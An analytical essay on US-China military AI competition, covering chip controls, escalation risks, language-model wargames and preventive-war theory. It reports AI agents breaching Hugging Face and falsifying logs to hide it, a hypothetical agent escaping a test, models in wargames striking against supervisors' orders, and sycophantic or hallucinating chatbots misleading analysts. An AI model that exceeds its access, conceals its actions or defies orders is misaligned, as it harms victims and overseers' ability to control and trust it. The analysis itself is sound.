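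The evidence on drones is mostly indirect. Caixin Global (2026) notes that China leads in robots on Stanford's figures, and its factories could probably build simple drones faster than American factories could. The Pentagon has also warned that China and Russia are ahead in developing autonomous weapons, according to the New York Times report that Harici summarises. But the Pentagon was pressing industry to speed up, so it had a reason to stress the danger. There is no good public count of how many military drones each country builds, and China's 200-drone test does not show who leads in swarms.

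A lead of a few months in AI models may not give a military much advantage. The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, points out that armed forces take years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the publication that once models are "good enough", the advantage moves to whoever deploys them faster and connects them better to command systems and operational data. He thinks most American projects get stuck between the prototype and a system that troops trust.

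The Cipher Brief also claims that China could make its technology companies work for its military "tomorrow", while the United States would first need to pass a law. This seems inconsistent with what the two militaries have done. The PLA was advertising for small prototypes in 2023 and 2024. American commanders used a commercial language model to help choose targets in Iran without a new law. On the public evidence, the United States is ahead in using AI in military command, although classified Chinese systems could change that assessment.

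American forces also have far more experience using AI in war. China last fought a large war in 1979, against Vietnam. But a war with China would be very different from the campaign against Iran. The PLA would try to cut the communications that American software depends on, and the Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud. The US Army is developing AI that works when communications fail, but the project is still at an early stage.

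### How the chip controls work

Since 2022 the United States has tried to protect its lead by restricting exports of advanced AI chips. Companies need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to sell certain chips to China. BIS used to refuse applications by default for Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip for training and running AI models. In December 2025 Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and in January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications case by case.

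*Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) lists the conditions attached to the licences. Sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for use in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, which also let the government charge a 25 per cent tariff when they entered the country. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company could buy up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

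Beijing then kept most of the chips out because it wanted Chinese companies to use domestic ones. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending approval to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. It has since stopped shipping them to China, and its interim chief executive did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

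Restrictions on sales did not stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule that took effect three days later. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting round the existing controls through data centres in third countries.

The rule depends on how much computing power a data centre provides to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure BIS uses to compare chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H200s. If a Norwegian data centre wanted to buy 5,000 H200s and rent 1,000 of them to the Dutch subsidiary of a Chinese company, a seller who knew of the plan would now need an American licence, even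 though the chips would never go to China, because the subsidiary's parent is Chinese and 1,000 chips exceed the limit. If the data centre rented out only 500, this part of the rule would not apply.

The rule can also apply to chips already abroad. If the Norwegian company bought its chips for local customers and later rented 1,000 to the Chinese subsidiary, it would need permission for the change, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Sellers must keep records of how foreign data centres check who owns their customers. BIS now also requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thinks the risk of diversion is higher there. American-owned buyers are exempt from this requirement.

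The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS used to advise that selling computing power as a service fell outside its export regulations, and it had backed a bill to extend its authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law. The law firm also sees evidence of a split within the administration, because BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

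### Do the controls slow Chinese military AI?

Supporters of tight controls argue that the chips a Chinese company uses to build a commercial model also help the PLA, which can buy or download the model. The PLA's requests for chips designed by Nvidia and AMD show that it wants American hardware. Washington critics of the H200 sales similarly argued that even a chip two generations behind Nvidia's best would strengthen China's AI.

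Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that keeping American companies out of the Chinese market would help their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the H200 licences by arguing that controlled sales would strengthen American technology. Huang had a commercial interest, but Beijing's decision to hold back the H200s suggests that Chinese leaders also think foreign chips would slow the growth of their own industry. Smuggling also weakens the controls, although the number of chips smuggled is not publicly known.

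How much chip controls slow the PLA probably depends on the military task. Software that recognises a vehicle in a drone's camera feed can run on a small chip, and many of the PLA's published requests were for modest prototypes. Chip controls are unlikely to hold those back for long. They have a better chance of slowing work that takes far more computing power, such as training a frontier model or running thousands of copies of one to look for weaknesses in American networks.

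No published evidence shows how much the controls have delayed any particular PLA system. The lag in Chinese models doesn't show this either, because no one can observe how far behind they would be without the controls. The November rule is too new to have shown any effect. China's commerce ministry has promised unspecified countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

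### What counts as an arms race

In the strict sense, an arms race occurs when two countries each build more weapons, or build them sooner, because of what the other is building. If both would have bought the same weapons anyway, they are modernising in parallel. Telling the two apart requires asking whether each country's programmes would have had the same size and timing if its rival had not been building up its forces.

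Whether the United States and China are in an arms race or modernising in parallel matters for a settlement because the two situations call for different bargains. In an arms race, each side could give up weapons that it wanted only because of the other, so both would lose fairly little by accepting a mutual limit. If they are modernising in parallel, each has its own reasons to continue, and would still have them even if its rival promised restraint.

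The United States and China are in an arms race in some areas and are mostly modernising in parallel in others. The clearest American reaction is Anduril's AI-supported aircraft, which went into production early because of China's parade, although Anduril had already planned to build it. This case would be an arms race only if China responded to the American speed-up, and there is no public evidence yet that it has.

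The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is a less clear case of an arms race. Rivalry with China may explain part of the money the Pentagon wants for autonomy, but Hegseth's main argument for the command is based on the war in Ukraine. The United States would have had reason to copy what worked there even if China had built no drones. American companies are spending on AI mostly to make money, and J.P. Morgan's researchers put that spending at $490 billion in 2025.

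Domestic aims explain a lot of Chinese spending too. China's 2017 national AI plan set targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030, and the latest five-year plan treats AI as a way to upgrade industry. The PLA wants decision-support systems partly because it doubts its own officers' judgment, which it would do whatever the Pentagon bought. It wants AI that can find submarines mainly because of American submarines, but the United States has had that fleet for decades, so even there China isn't responding to a new American build-up.

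The nuclear competition comes closer to the strict definition of an arms race, because each side's forces give the other a reason to build more. How much AI adds to this is unknown.

Chips are where it is easiest to see the two governments reacting to each other. American controls gave China another reason to develop its own chips, Chinese companies rented American chips abroad, and Washington then restricted renting. But these chips are mostly for civilian use, so this is economic competition with military consequences, not an arms race in the strict sense.

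### Is China racing to superintelligence?

People who talk about an AI race often assume it has a finish line, usually superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task. (The Trump administration also uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, as BIS did when it announced the November rule.) Werbach (2025) argues in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that China sees AI as "a means rather than an end". He says leading Chinese developers think less about human-level general AI than American ones do, and Beijing wants AI mainly for economic growth and international influence. He contrasts this with the Trump administration's AI plan, subtitled "Winning the Race".

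JPMorganChase similarly argues that American policy bets on the most capable models bringing a decisive advantage, while China bets on spreading cheaper, "good enough" models through its economy and selling them abroad. The H200s held in Hong Kong support this reading. If China's government believed that superintelligence was close and that the first country to build it would dominate the rest, it would have had a strong reason to let 600,000 powerful chips in.

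One reply is that China may be concentrating on cheap models because it is short of advanced chips. That would make sense whatever its ultimate goals, so its present strategy doesn't show what it would do with more chips. Holding back the H200s could also be a bet that Chinese chips will support a bigger effort later. Outsiders cannot rule out a secret programme, and Carlos Perez, a security specialist interviewed by The Cipher Brief, notes that China has models it has not made public.

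Another reply is that China wants to lead in AI. American intelligence agencies concluded in March 2026 that it aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. But leading could mean having the most widely used models and the most automated factories, neither of which requires superintelligence. American goals are also more varied than the country's slogans suggest. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, described the goal as having American models on American hardware do as much of the world's AI work as possible, which means competing for customers.

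Werbach's view is probably the better account of what Beijing has done so far, but it is a less reliable basis for predicting what Beijing would do if its chip shortage eased. It is also only partly reassuring for the Pentagon, because China could use ordinary AI to find American submarines and disable American satellites even if it never tried to build superintelligence.

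## How military AI could cause a war by mistake

Two governments can end up in a war that neither chose. Accidental escalation begins with an act that nobody in authority ordered, such as a faulty system firing a missile. Inadvertent escalation begins with a deliberate act that provokes the rival far more than expected. A navy might stop a foreign ship to search it for weapons, and the ship's government might treat the search as an attack. Preventive war is a separate problem, because a government starts one on purpose.

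AI could contribute to either kind of escalation. Machines could act too fast for anyone to review their actions, or officers could have time to review them but trust the machine anyway. An AI system could misread intelligence or invent it. An AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, could break into another country's computers without orders, and that country could mistake the intrusion for an attack ordered by a government. People would still have a chance to stop any of these errors from causing escalation, but whether they did would depend largely on what they could see and how much time they had.

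### Too fast to review

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) traces the worry about speed to Paul Scharre, who warned that algorithms could outpace human deliberation, and James Johnson, who argued that shorter decision times could undermine the careful signalling that nuclear stability depends on.

Suppose American and Chinese drone boats are shadowing each other east of Taiwan, and a Chinese boat swerves to avoid a fishing net. Software on the nearest American boat classifies the swerve as an attempt to ram and opens fire. The other Chinese boats are programmed to fire on anything that fires on them. Ten seconds later both sides have lost boats, and neither commander has heard about the net. Each now has to decide whether to attack the ships that launched the other side's boats, and each has a recording that seems to show the other side attacking first.

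Something similar happened in finance on 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by about 9 per cent and recovered most of the loss in little more than half an hour, partly because automated trading programs were reacting to one another. Exchanges cancelled many of the trades and regulators introduced new automatic pauses, but no equivalent authority could impose a pause on two rival navies.

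No publicly known war has started this way, and governments have often accepted the loss of machines. Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, and Trump called off the retaliatory strikes at the last minute. In the Taiwan example, the commanders could also stop after losing a few boats. Stopping would be much harder if the next target were a crewed ship with a missile less than two minutes away, because its captain would have to rely on the same kind of software to survive.

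### Trusting the advice

In slower decisions, people may fail to check a machine's work even though they have time. Defense One (2026), an American defence-news outlet, describes two studies of how people use language models. Wharton researchers found that users spent less and less time scrutinising the results and relied on the AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that chatbots' habit of agreeing with their users gave people false confidence and reinforced their existing views. Defense One also quotes a warning that AI can discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition that helps them spot rare exceptions. Surprise attacks and convincing false alarms are both exceptions of this kind.

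A chatbot that agrees too readily with its users could start a war over several days. Suppose a staff officer suspects that China is about to blockade Taiwan. He asks a chatbot whether recent ship movements fit that theory. It answers that they do, lists the evidence, and drafts a recommendation to send a carrier group. A general reads the draft, finds it clear and well supported, and orders the ships to sail. China sees them coming and moves its missile launchers out of their bases. The officer gives this news to the chatbot, which treats it as further evidence of a coming attack. When a Chinese destroyer then cuts across an American ship's path, the American captain fires first because he has been told for three days to expect an attack.

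Neither study appears to have tested officers in a crisis. Training might make officers more sceptical than ordinary users, although time pressure would tend to make them less so. In real operations, over-trust can be hard to separate from other mistakes, as it was in the Minab school strike.

### The report on the Chinese ship

The clearest known case of AI bringing American forces close to a confrontation with China occurred in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. CNN broke the story on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which describes an intelligence report claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Other news organisations have repeated CNN's story without adding their own sources, so their coverage does not confirm it.

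According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered both the error and the role of AI.

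Some of these details have better support than others. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), four of CNN's sources described plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two, along with another source, said aircraft were already in the air. A single source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the cargo really was, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

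It is reasonably well established that American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of a false report written with AI, although the account comes only from one outlet's anonymous sources. The claim that this nearly caused a war is one person's opinion, which War on the Rocks later repeated without adding evidence.

Several more things would have had to go wrong. The boarding party would have landed, and someone on the ship would have had to resist. China has kept warships in the Gulf of Aden since 2008, and one of them might have come to help. American commanders who still believed the report would have had a strong reason to continue, because they thought they were stopping nuclear weapons components. It is easy to imagine the two navies firing on each other at that point, but either government could still have pulled back.

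A similar case in 1993 infuriated Beijing but ended without fighting. The United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found no such chemicals. The case also shows that analysts can be wrong about a ship's cargo even when they don't use AI.

AI probably added speed and polish in 2026. A commander might have some doubts about a chatbot's answer on a screen, but can't easily tell the same answer in the standard format from work that took a team a week. One of CNN's sources said, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* adds that parts of the American government use different AI systems under different rules, with no single standard for checking the systems' output.

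Știrile ProTV's Romanian-language report *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* relays one source's claim that other AI tools in the intelligence agencies have also "hallucinated", meaning they stated false information as fact. Several sources thought younger analysts were especially likely to trust the tools without questioning them enough. Older officials, including some who support using AI, said AI had pressured analysts to produce intelligence faster.

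The episode is more worrying if officials took a second look only because one officer happened to be suspicious, since the next false report may then get through. If checking the source of a report is a routine step before any boarding, the safeguard worked, although later than it should have.

### When an AI agent breaks in

In July 2026, AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that nearly 700 agents did this during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. There is no sign that any government ordered either intrusion.

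Working out who is behind a cyberattack is called attribution. Investigators look at the tools the intruder used, the computers the attack came through, and who would have wanted what the intruder took. AI agents make these clues less useful. The tool may be a commercial model with millions of customers, or an open-weight model that anyone can run. The agent may have hijacked the computers it came through. It may have chosen its target only as a step in an unrelated task, so investigators who look for a motive may suspect the wrong party. If the agent has also falsified the logs, they may not even know what it did.

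The developer may not know who carried out an attack either. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, says that OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible.

Suppose that an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company during a crisis over Taiwan and gets into the network of a Chinese port. The cranes stop working. Chinese investigators find an American model, a route through servers in Japan and a set of altered logs. Beijing demands an explanation. Washington truthfully replies that it ordered nothing, but Beijing can't rely on this denial because Washington would also deny an attack it had ordered. Chinese planners expect a modern war to open with attacks on networks, so they may feel that they cannot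 wait a week for a better answer. They disable the computers at an American base in the Pacific. American commanders know that they did not attack the port, so they see this as an unprovoked attack and sink a Chinese ship that is tracking their fleet. The escalation was accidental at first, but became inadvertent when Beijing chose to retaliate.

Chinese experts share this concern. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues that governments may increasingly see system failures as signs of hostile intent, because they will find it harder to tell a malfunction from unintended escalation or a deliberate attack. A government that had ordered an attack could also blame it on a runaway AI agent. Once other governments know this, they have less reason to believe that explanation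 when it is true.

The known incidents were easier to handle than one between the United States and China would be. Hugging Face and Australia had no reason to think that Washington was attacking them, and OpenAI had good reasons to admit what had happened. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 would help only if the government responsible knew what its companies' agents had done. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring companies to report serious incidents.

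### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see whether they escalate. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models that are now several generations old: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base. GPT-4-Base was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

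In each game, eight copies of one model each ran a country for 14 turns, with each turn representing a day. On every turn, a country could send messages and choose up to three other actions from a fixed list, which ranged from trade talks and disarmament to invasion and nuclear attack. A separate model described the consequences. Each game began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident. The researchers ran each model ten times from each starting point, for a total of 150 games. They told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences.

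Each action had a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant move towards de-escalation over the games. GPT-3.5's score rose the most. In games with no initial incident, its average rose from about 10 to 26. (The paper reports this as a rise of 256 per cent, but it is 156 per cent.) All the models also built up their armed forces, even though the available actions included disarmament.

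GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. In games with no initial incident, nuclear attacks made up only 0.21 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions, but each game had hundreds of actions, so GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear attacks per game. For GPT-4-Base the share was about 7 per cent. The gap between GPT-4-Base and GPT-4 suggests that safety training makes a large difference.

Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with human national-security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were very sensitive to how the scenario was framed, and did not account realistically for differences between opponents. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 newer models, including some designed to reason at length before answering. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*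 (2026) reports that better reasoning did not remove the danger, and that in some runs models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

Payne's own experiment used more recent models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two players led rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve games had a deadline. On each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. They then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

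The game also included accidents. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. The player learned that this was an accident, but the opponent saw only the action.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. The table shows how often each model reached each level. Each model played 14 times, counting its game against itself twice because it played both sides.

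| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (once, by choice) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (twice, both by accident) |

The paper's main text makes clear that GPT-5.2 chose actions short of all-out war and the accident rule escalated them, although some footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war. In one of these games, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini expected a conventional attack at most. With the deadline close, GPT-5.2 ordered nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets in the disputed area, and the accident rule turned them into all-out war. Once a player has escalated almost to all-out war, even a small accidental escalation can start one.

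The deadline seems to have made GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons, which it did in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the deadline games also had different storylines, so he cannot fully separate the two effects. Nuclear threats mostly failed, with the opponent stepping back after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level moves. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

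### How much weight the games can bear

Payne concludes that the taboo against using nuclear weapons is "no impediment" to these models. The rules of his game give a less alarming explanation for at least part of the result. On each turn, the player that escalated more gained territory in proportion to how much further it had gone, and a large enough lead won the game. Mutual destruction occurred only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so a player that chose it alone could win. The models could see from past turns how much territory escalation had gained them. Because the game rewarded escalation and did not penalize millions of deaths, a good player would escalate even if it would advise a real president not to.

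Payne also did not run the same game with human teams. Rivera and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people playing similar wargames tended to be more cautious than their models, and Lamparth's comparison suggests the same. But people escalate in wargames too. According to the political scientist Paul Bracken, the imaginary war with the Soviet Union in Proud Prophet, a secret American exercise of 1983, ended in a full nuclear exchange. Without results from people playing Payne's game, nobody can say how much of the 95 per cent comes from the models and how much from the game.

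The results also depend on wording. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) describes research in which rephrasing a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed the models' decisions. In another study it cites, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. The benchmark tries to account for this by repeating each question with the answers in random order and by adding different framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios. Payne's experiment, with only 21 games, could not do much of this, and he acknowledges that the sample is too small for firm statistical conclusions.

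The games are therefore poor evidence of how likely a language model is to start a nuclear war, but better evidence that nobody can predict its advice. An officer who tested an AI adviser in calm, open-ended exercises might conclude that it was cautious, as GPT-5.2 mostly was, and discover in a crisis with a deadline that it wasn't. A software update or a change in the instructions could also change its advice without anyone noticing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* goes further and claims that there is no way to verify that an advanced model will not make catastrophic decisions in military use.

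Neither Washington nor Beijing is known to be planning to let a language model command its forces, whereas in these experiments no human made the final decision. The experiments are relevant to real crises mainly because a model could influence the officers who read its advice. Officers who question an aggressive recommendation can treat it like any other bad advice, but the model's tendencies matter much more if officers behave like the users in the Wharton study.

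### Could AI prevent false alarms?

People and machines have made dangerous mistakes without AI. In September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he did not believe the Americans would start a war with only five. In July 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

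Better software might have helped in these cases. A system that compared the satellite signal with the position of the sun could have warned Petrov about the reflection, and one that detected the crew contradicting their own instruments could have alerted the Vincennes' captain. In the case of the Chinese ship, a second system that checked the first one's conclusion for errors might have caught the mistake before the report went out. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua University, writes in the collection by Xiao and colleagues that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and that both sides should consider its potential benefits there. He does not name the benefits, and there is little public evidence for them.

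The strongest argument for using AI this way is that two independent systems are much less likely to be wrong at the same time than either is alone. If two warning systems each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on the same day about once in 2,700 years. But if half of each system's false alarms come from a flaw they share, such as errors in the same training data, this will happen about once every five and a half years. Two AI systems built from the same commercial model may share many flaws. Requiring both systems to agree before raising the alarm also makes it more likely that a real attack will go unnoticed.

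Engineers would have trouble measuring any of this in advance. No country has ever launched a nuclear attack on another nuclear power, so a warning system has to be trained on simulated attacks. Petrov doubted the warning of five missiles because of knowledge that wasn't in the data in front of him, and it is hard to know whether a system trained on simulations would also have discounted it.

The risk of war by mistake also depends on how commanders use the time AI saves them. If software finds a possible threat ten minutes sooner, they can spend those ten minutes checking it or act ten minutes earlier. The pace of the first American strikes on Iran suggests they may well act earlier.

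## Why a coming lead in AI could make war look rational

Governments also start wars on purpose, sometimes because they expect the balance of power to worsen if they wait. This is called preventive war. The philosopher Goldstein gives two examples in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from building nuclear weapons, and some scholars think Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia from growing stronger. Several writers on AI fear that Washington or Beijing could reason the same way if the other seemed close to superintelligence. Their argument relies on a general theory of war from the 1990s.

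### The bargain that war wastes

War kills people and destroys property, so if two governments knew how a war between them would end, both would do better to accept that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked what stops them from doing so.

He imagines two people dividing $100. They can agree on a split or fight. Fighting costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. A fight is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30, such as $60 and $40.

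The same reasoning works for other odds. If the prize is worth 1, the first state's chance of winning is *p*, and the two sides' costs are *a* and *b*, measured as shares of the prize, then war is worth *p* − *a* to the first state and 1 − *p* − *b* to the second. The first state prefers peace if its share *x* is more than *p* − *a*. The second state keeps 1 − *x*, so it prefers peace if *x* is less than *p* + *b*. With even odds and costs of 0.2 each, both prefer peace when *x* is between 0.3 and 0.7, as in the $100 dispute. Such a range exists whenever war is costly, even if one side is much more likely to win.

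How much a state's losses in war matter to it depends on how much it wants the prize. Losing 10,000 soldiers matters far less to a state fighting for its survival than to one fighting over a reef. Fearon also assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling, so they would take half the prize for certain over a coin toss for all of it.

### Why states still fight

Fearon finds three explanations for why rational leaders might go to war. One is private information, meaning what a state knows about its own strength or resolve and has reason to hide or misstate. If both people in the $100 dispute are sure of winning, each expects $80 from a fight and no split can satisfy them. Telling each other how strong they are won't settle it, because each gets a better deal by exaggerating. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, mentions a story that the Soviet Union flew the same planes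 over a military parade twice to make its air force look bigger. He thinks AI will make this problem worse, because satellites can show how many data centres a country has but not which programs they are running, and companies may keep their best models to themselves for longer.

Another explanation is that some prizes cannot be divided. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which only one could hold. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, because states can usually add money or other issues to a deal. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that even an indivisible prize does not by itself make war rational. If a war would give one side a 70 per cent chance of the prize, a lottery with the same odds would give it the same chance without the destruction. The obstacle is that the loser of the lottery might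 refuse to hand over the prize. This would apply to Taiwan too if its status is indivisible.

That leaves the commitment problem, which is that a state cannot bind itself to keep a promise once it would gain by breaking it. Fearon uses it to correct the usual account of preventive war, in which a declining state attacks simply because its rival is growing. A rising state doesn't want to be attacked while it is still weak, so it has strong reason to offer generous terms. An explanation of preventive war must therefore show why the declining state cannot accept them.

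### A promise that stops paying

Suppose states A and B both claim a gas field that will be worth 1 this decade and 1 the next. A war now would settle who gets it for both decades and cost each side 0.1 per decade. A would have an 80 per cent chance of winning, but B is developing AI that will cut that chance to 10 per cent by the next decade.

If A attacks now, it can expect 0.8 in each decade, or a total of 1.4 after its costs. B can expect 0.2. If A waits, the most B can give it this decade is the whole field, worth 1. Next decade B could get 0.8 by fighting, so it will not leave A more than 0.2. A attacks because peace is worth at most 1.2 to it, less than the 1.4 it expects from war.

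Both sides would have been better off with a binding agreement that gave A 1.5 and B 0.5 over the two decades. B would sign it, but keeping it would mean giving A half of next decade's gas when A could no longer force B to hand over more than a fifth. Neither side is misinformed or irrational. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the same problem, in which both states would prefer a guarantee to a war but know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

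Powell showed that a shift in power causes this when it is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the total to be divided minus what the two sides could get by fighting. The gas is worth 2 and war would leave the two sides with 1.6 between them, so the surplus is 0.4. B's payoff from war rises by 0.6, from 0.2 now to 0.8 next decade. That is more than the surplus, so no promise that B would keep is enough to stop A from fighting now. If A's later chance of winning were 40 per cent instead of 10, the shift would be only 0.3 and peace would be possible.

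The speed of the shift also matters, because Powell's condition concerns how far power shifts from one round of bargaining to the next. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can make a series of modest concessions. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon on this point, and research by the political scientist Jack Levy, who found that leaders of declining states treat a fast shift as a sign that their rival will end up far ahead.

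A concession can also shift the balance of power. Powell mentions the Golan Heights, high ground that gives a military advantage to whoever holds it. A state that gives it up in a peace deal is weaker in the next dispute. Similarly, if Washington gave China a large supply of advanced chips in exchange for restraint, China might be able to demand more a few years later.

### From the gas field to superintelligence

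This reasoning applies to AI only if superintelligence would do to a rival what B's AI does to A. Writers call the result a "decisive strategic advantage" or a "decisive military advantage", meaning that no other state could effectively resist. Delaney thinks a country that built superintelligence alone would have a better than even chance of gaining such an advantage. If it did, by definition nobody could make it keep its earlier promises. He stresses that other countries would not object to superintelligence itself. If its owner could guarantee that it would share the wealth and leave them alone, they would much prefer that to risking nuclear war.

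In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply the same logic to the American case for racing to build superintelligence. Supporters of a race usually argue that China would gain a decisive military advantage if it got there first. But if Chinese leaders also think the winner would gain such an advantage, they have just as much reason to stop an American project, by force if necessary. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a state to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, the project might stay secret, or the rivals might think they could win the race themselves. Both authors consider secrecy almost impossible for a project of this size. Prominent Americans have also made Beijing's suspicions easy to justify. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that democracies could use AI to achieve an "eternal 1991",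 a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who supports racing because they expect superintelligence to be decisive must also accept the danger of war. They don't themselves claim that it would be decisive.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI-safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposes using the threat of attack to preserve stability. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, if one state tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, at first perhaps by secretly corrupting the training of its models and if necessary by destroying data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would try. The paper compares the result to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which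 neither side dared to use nuclear weapons. In the gas-field example, B would give up its AI project because it knew that A would wreck it, and the balance of power would not change.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, thinks this gets the Cold War backwards. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, each side would have to be permanently ready to strike first, based on uncertain information about what was happening inside the other's computers. RAND has published much of the critical work on this subject.

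### What would have to be true

In the gas-field example, A attacks because B's lead would be decisive, A sees it coming, a war now would prevent it, and the losses from that war would be small compared with the prize. Peace becomes possible if any one of these four conditions changes.

| Change to the example | War now gives A | Peace gives A at most | Can B buy peace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.4 | 1.2 | No |
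| A's later chance of winning falls only to 40% | 1.4 | 1.5 | Yes |
| A thinks B has only a 50% chance of getting the lead | 1.4 | 1.55 | Yes |
| War settles only the first decade | 0.9 | 1.2 | Yes |
| War costs each side 0.3 per decade | 1.0 | 1.4 | Yes |

The example also assumes that A starts out strong. If its chance of winning a war today were 50 per cent, attacking would be worth only 0.8. The example therefore does not fit the United States and China well. The United States has the stronger armed forces but is also ahead in AI, so it has less to fear from waiting. China is behind in frontier models, but its leaders probably could not count on winning a war now.

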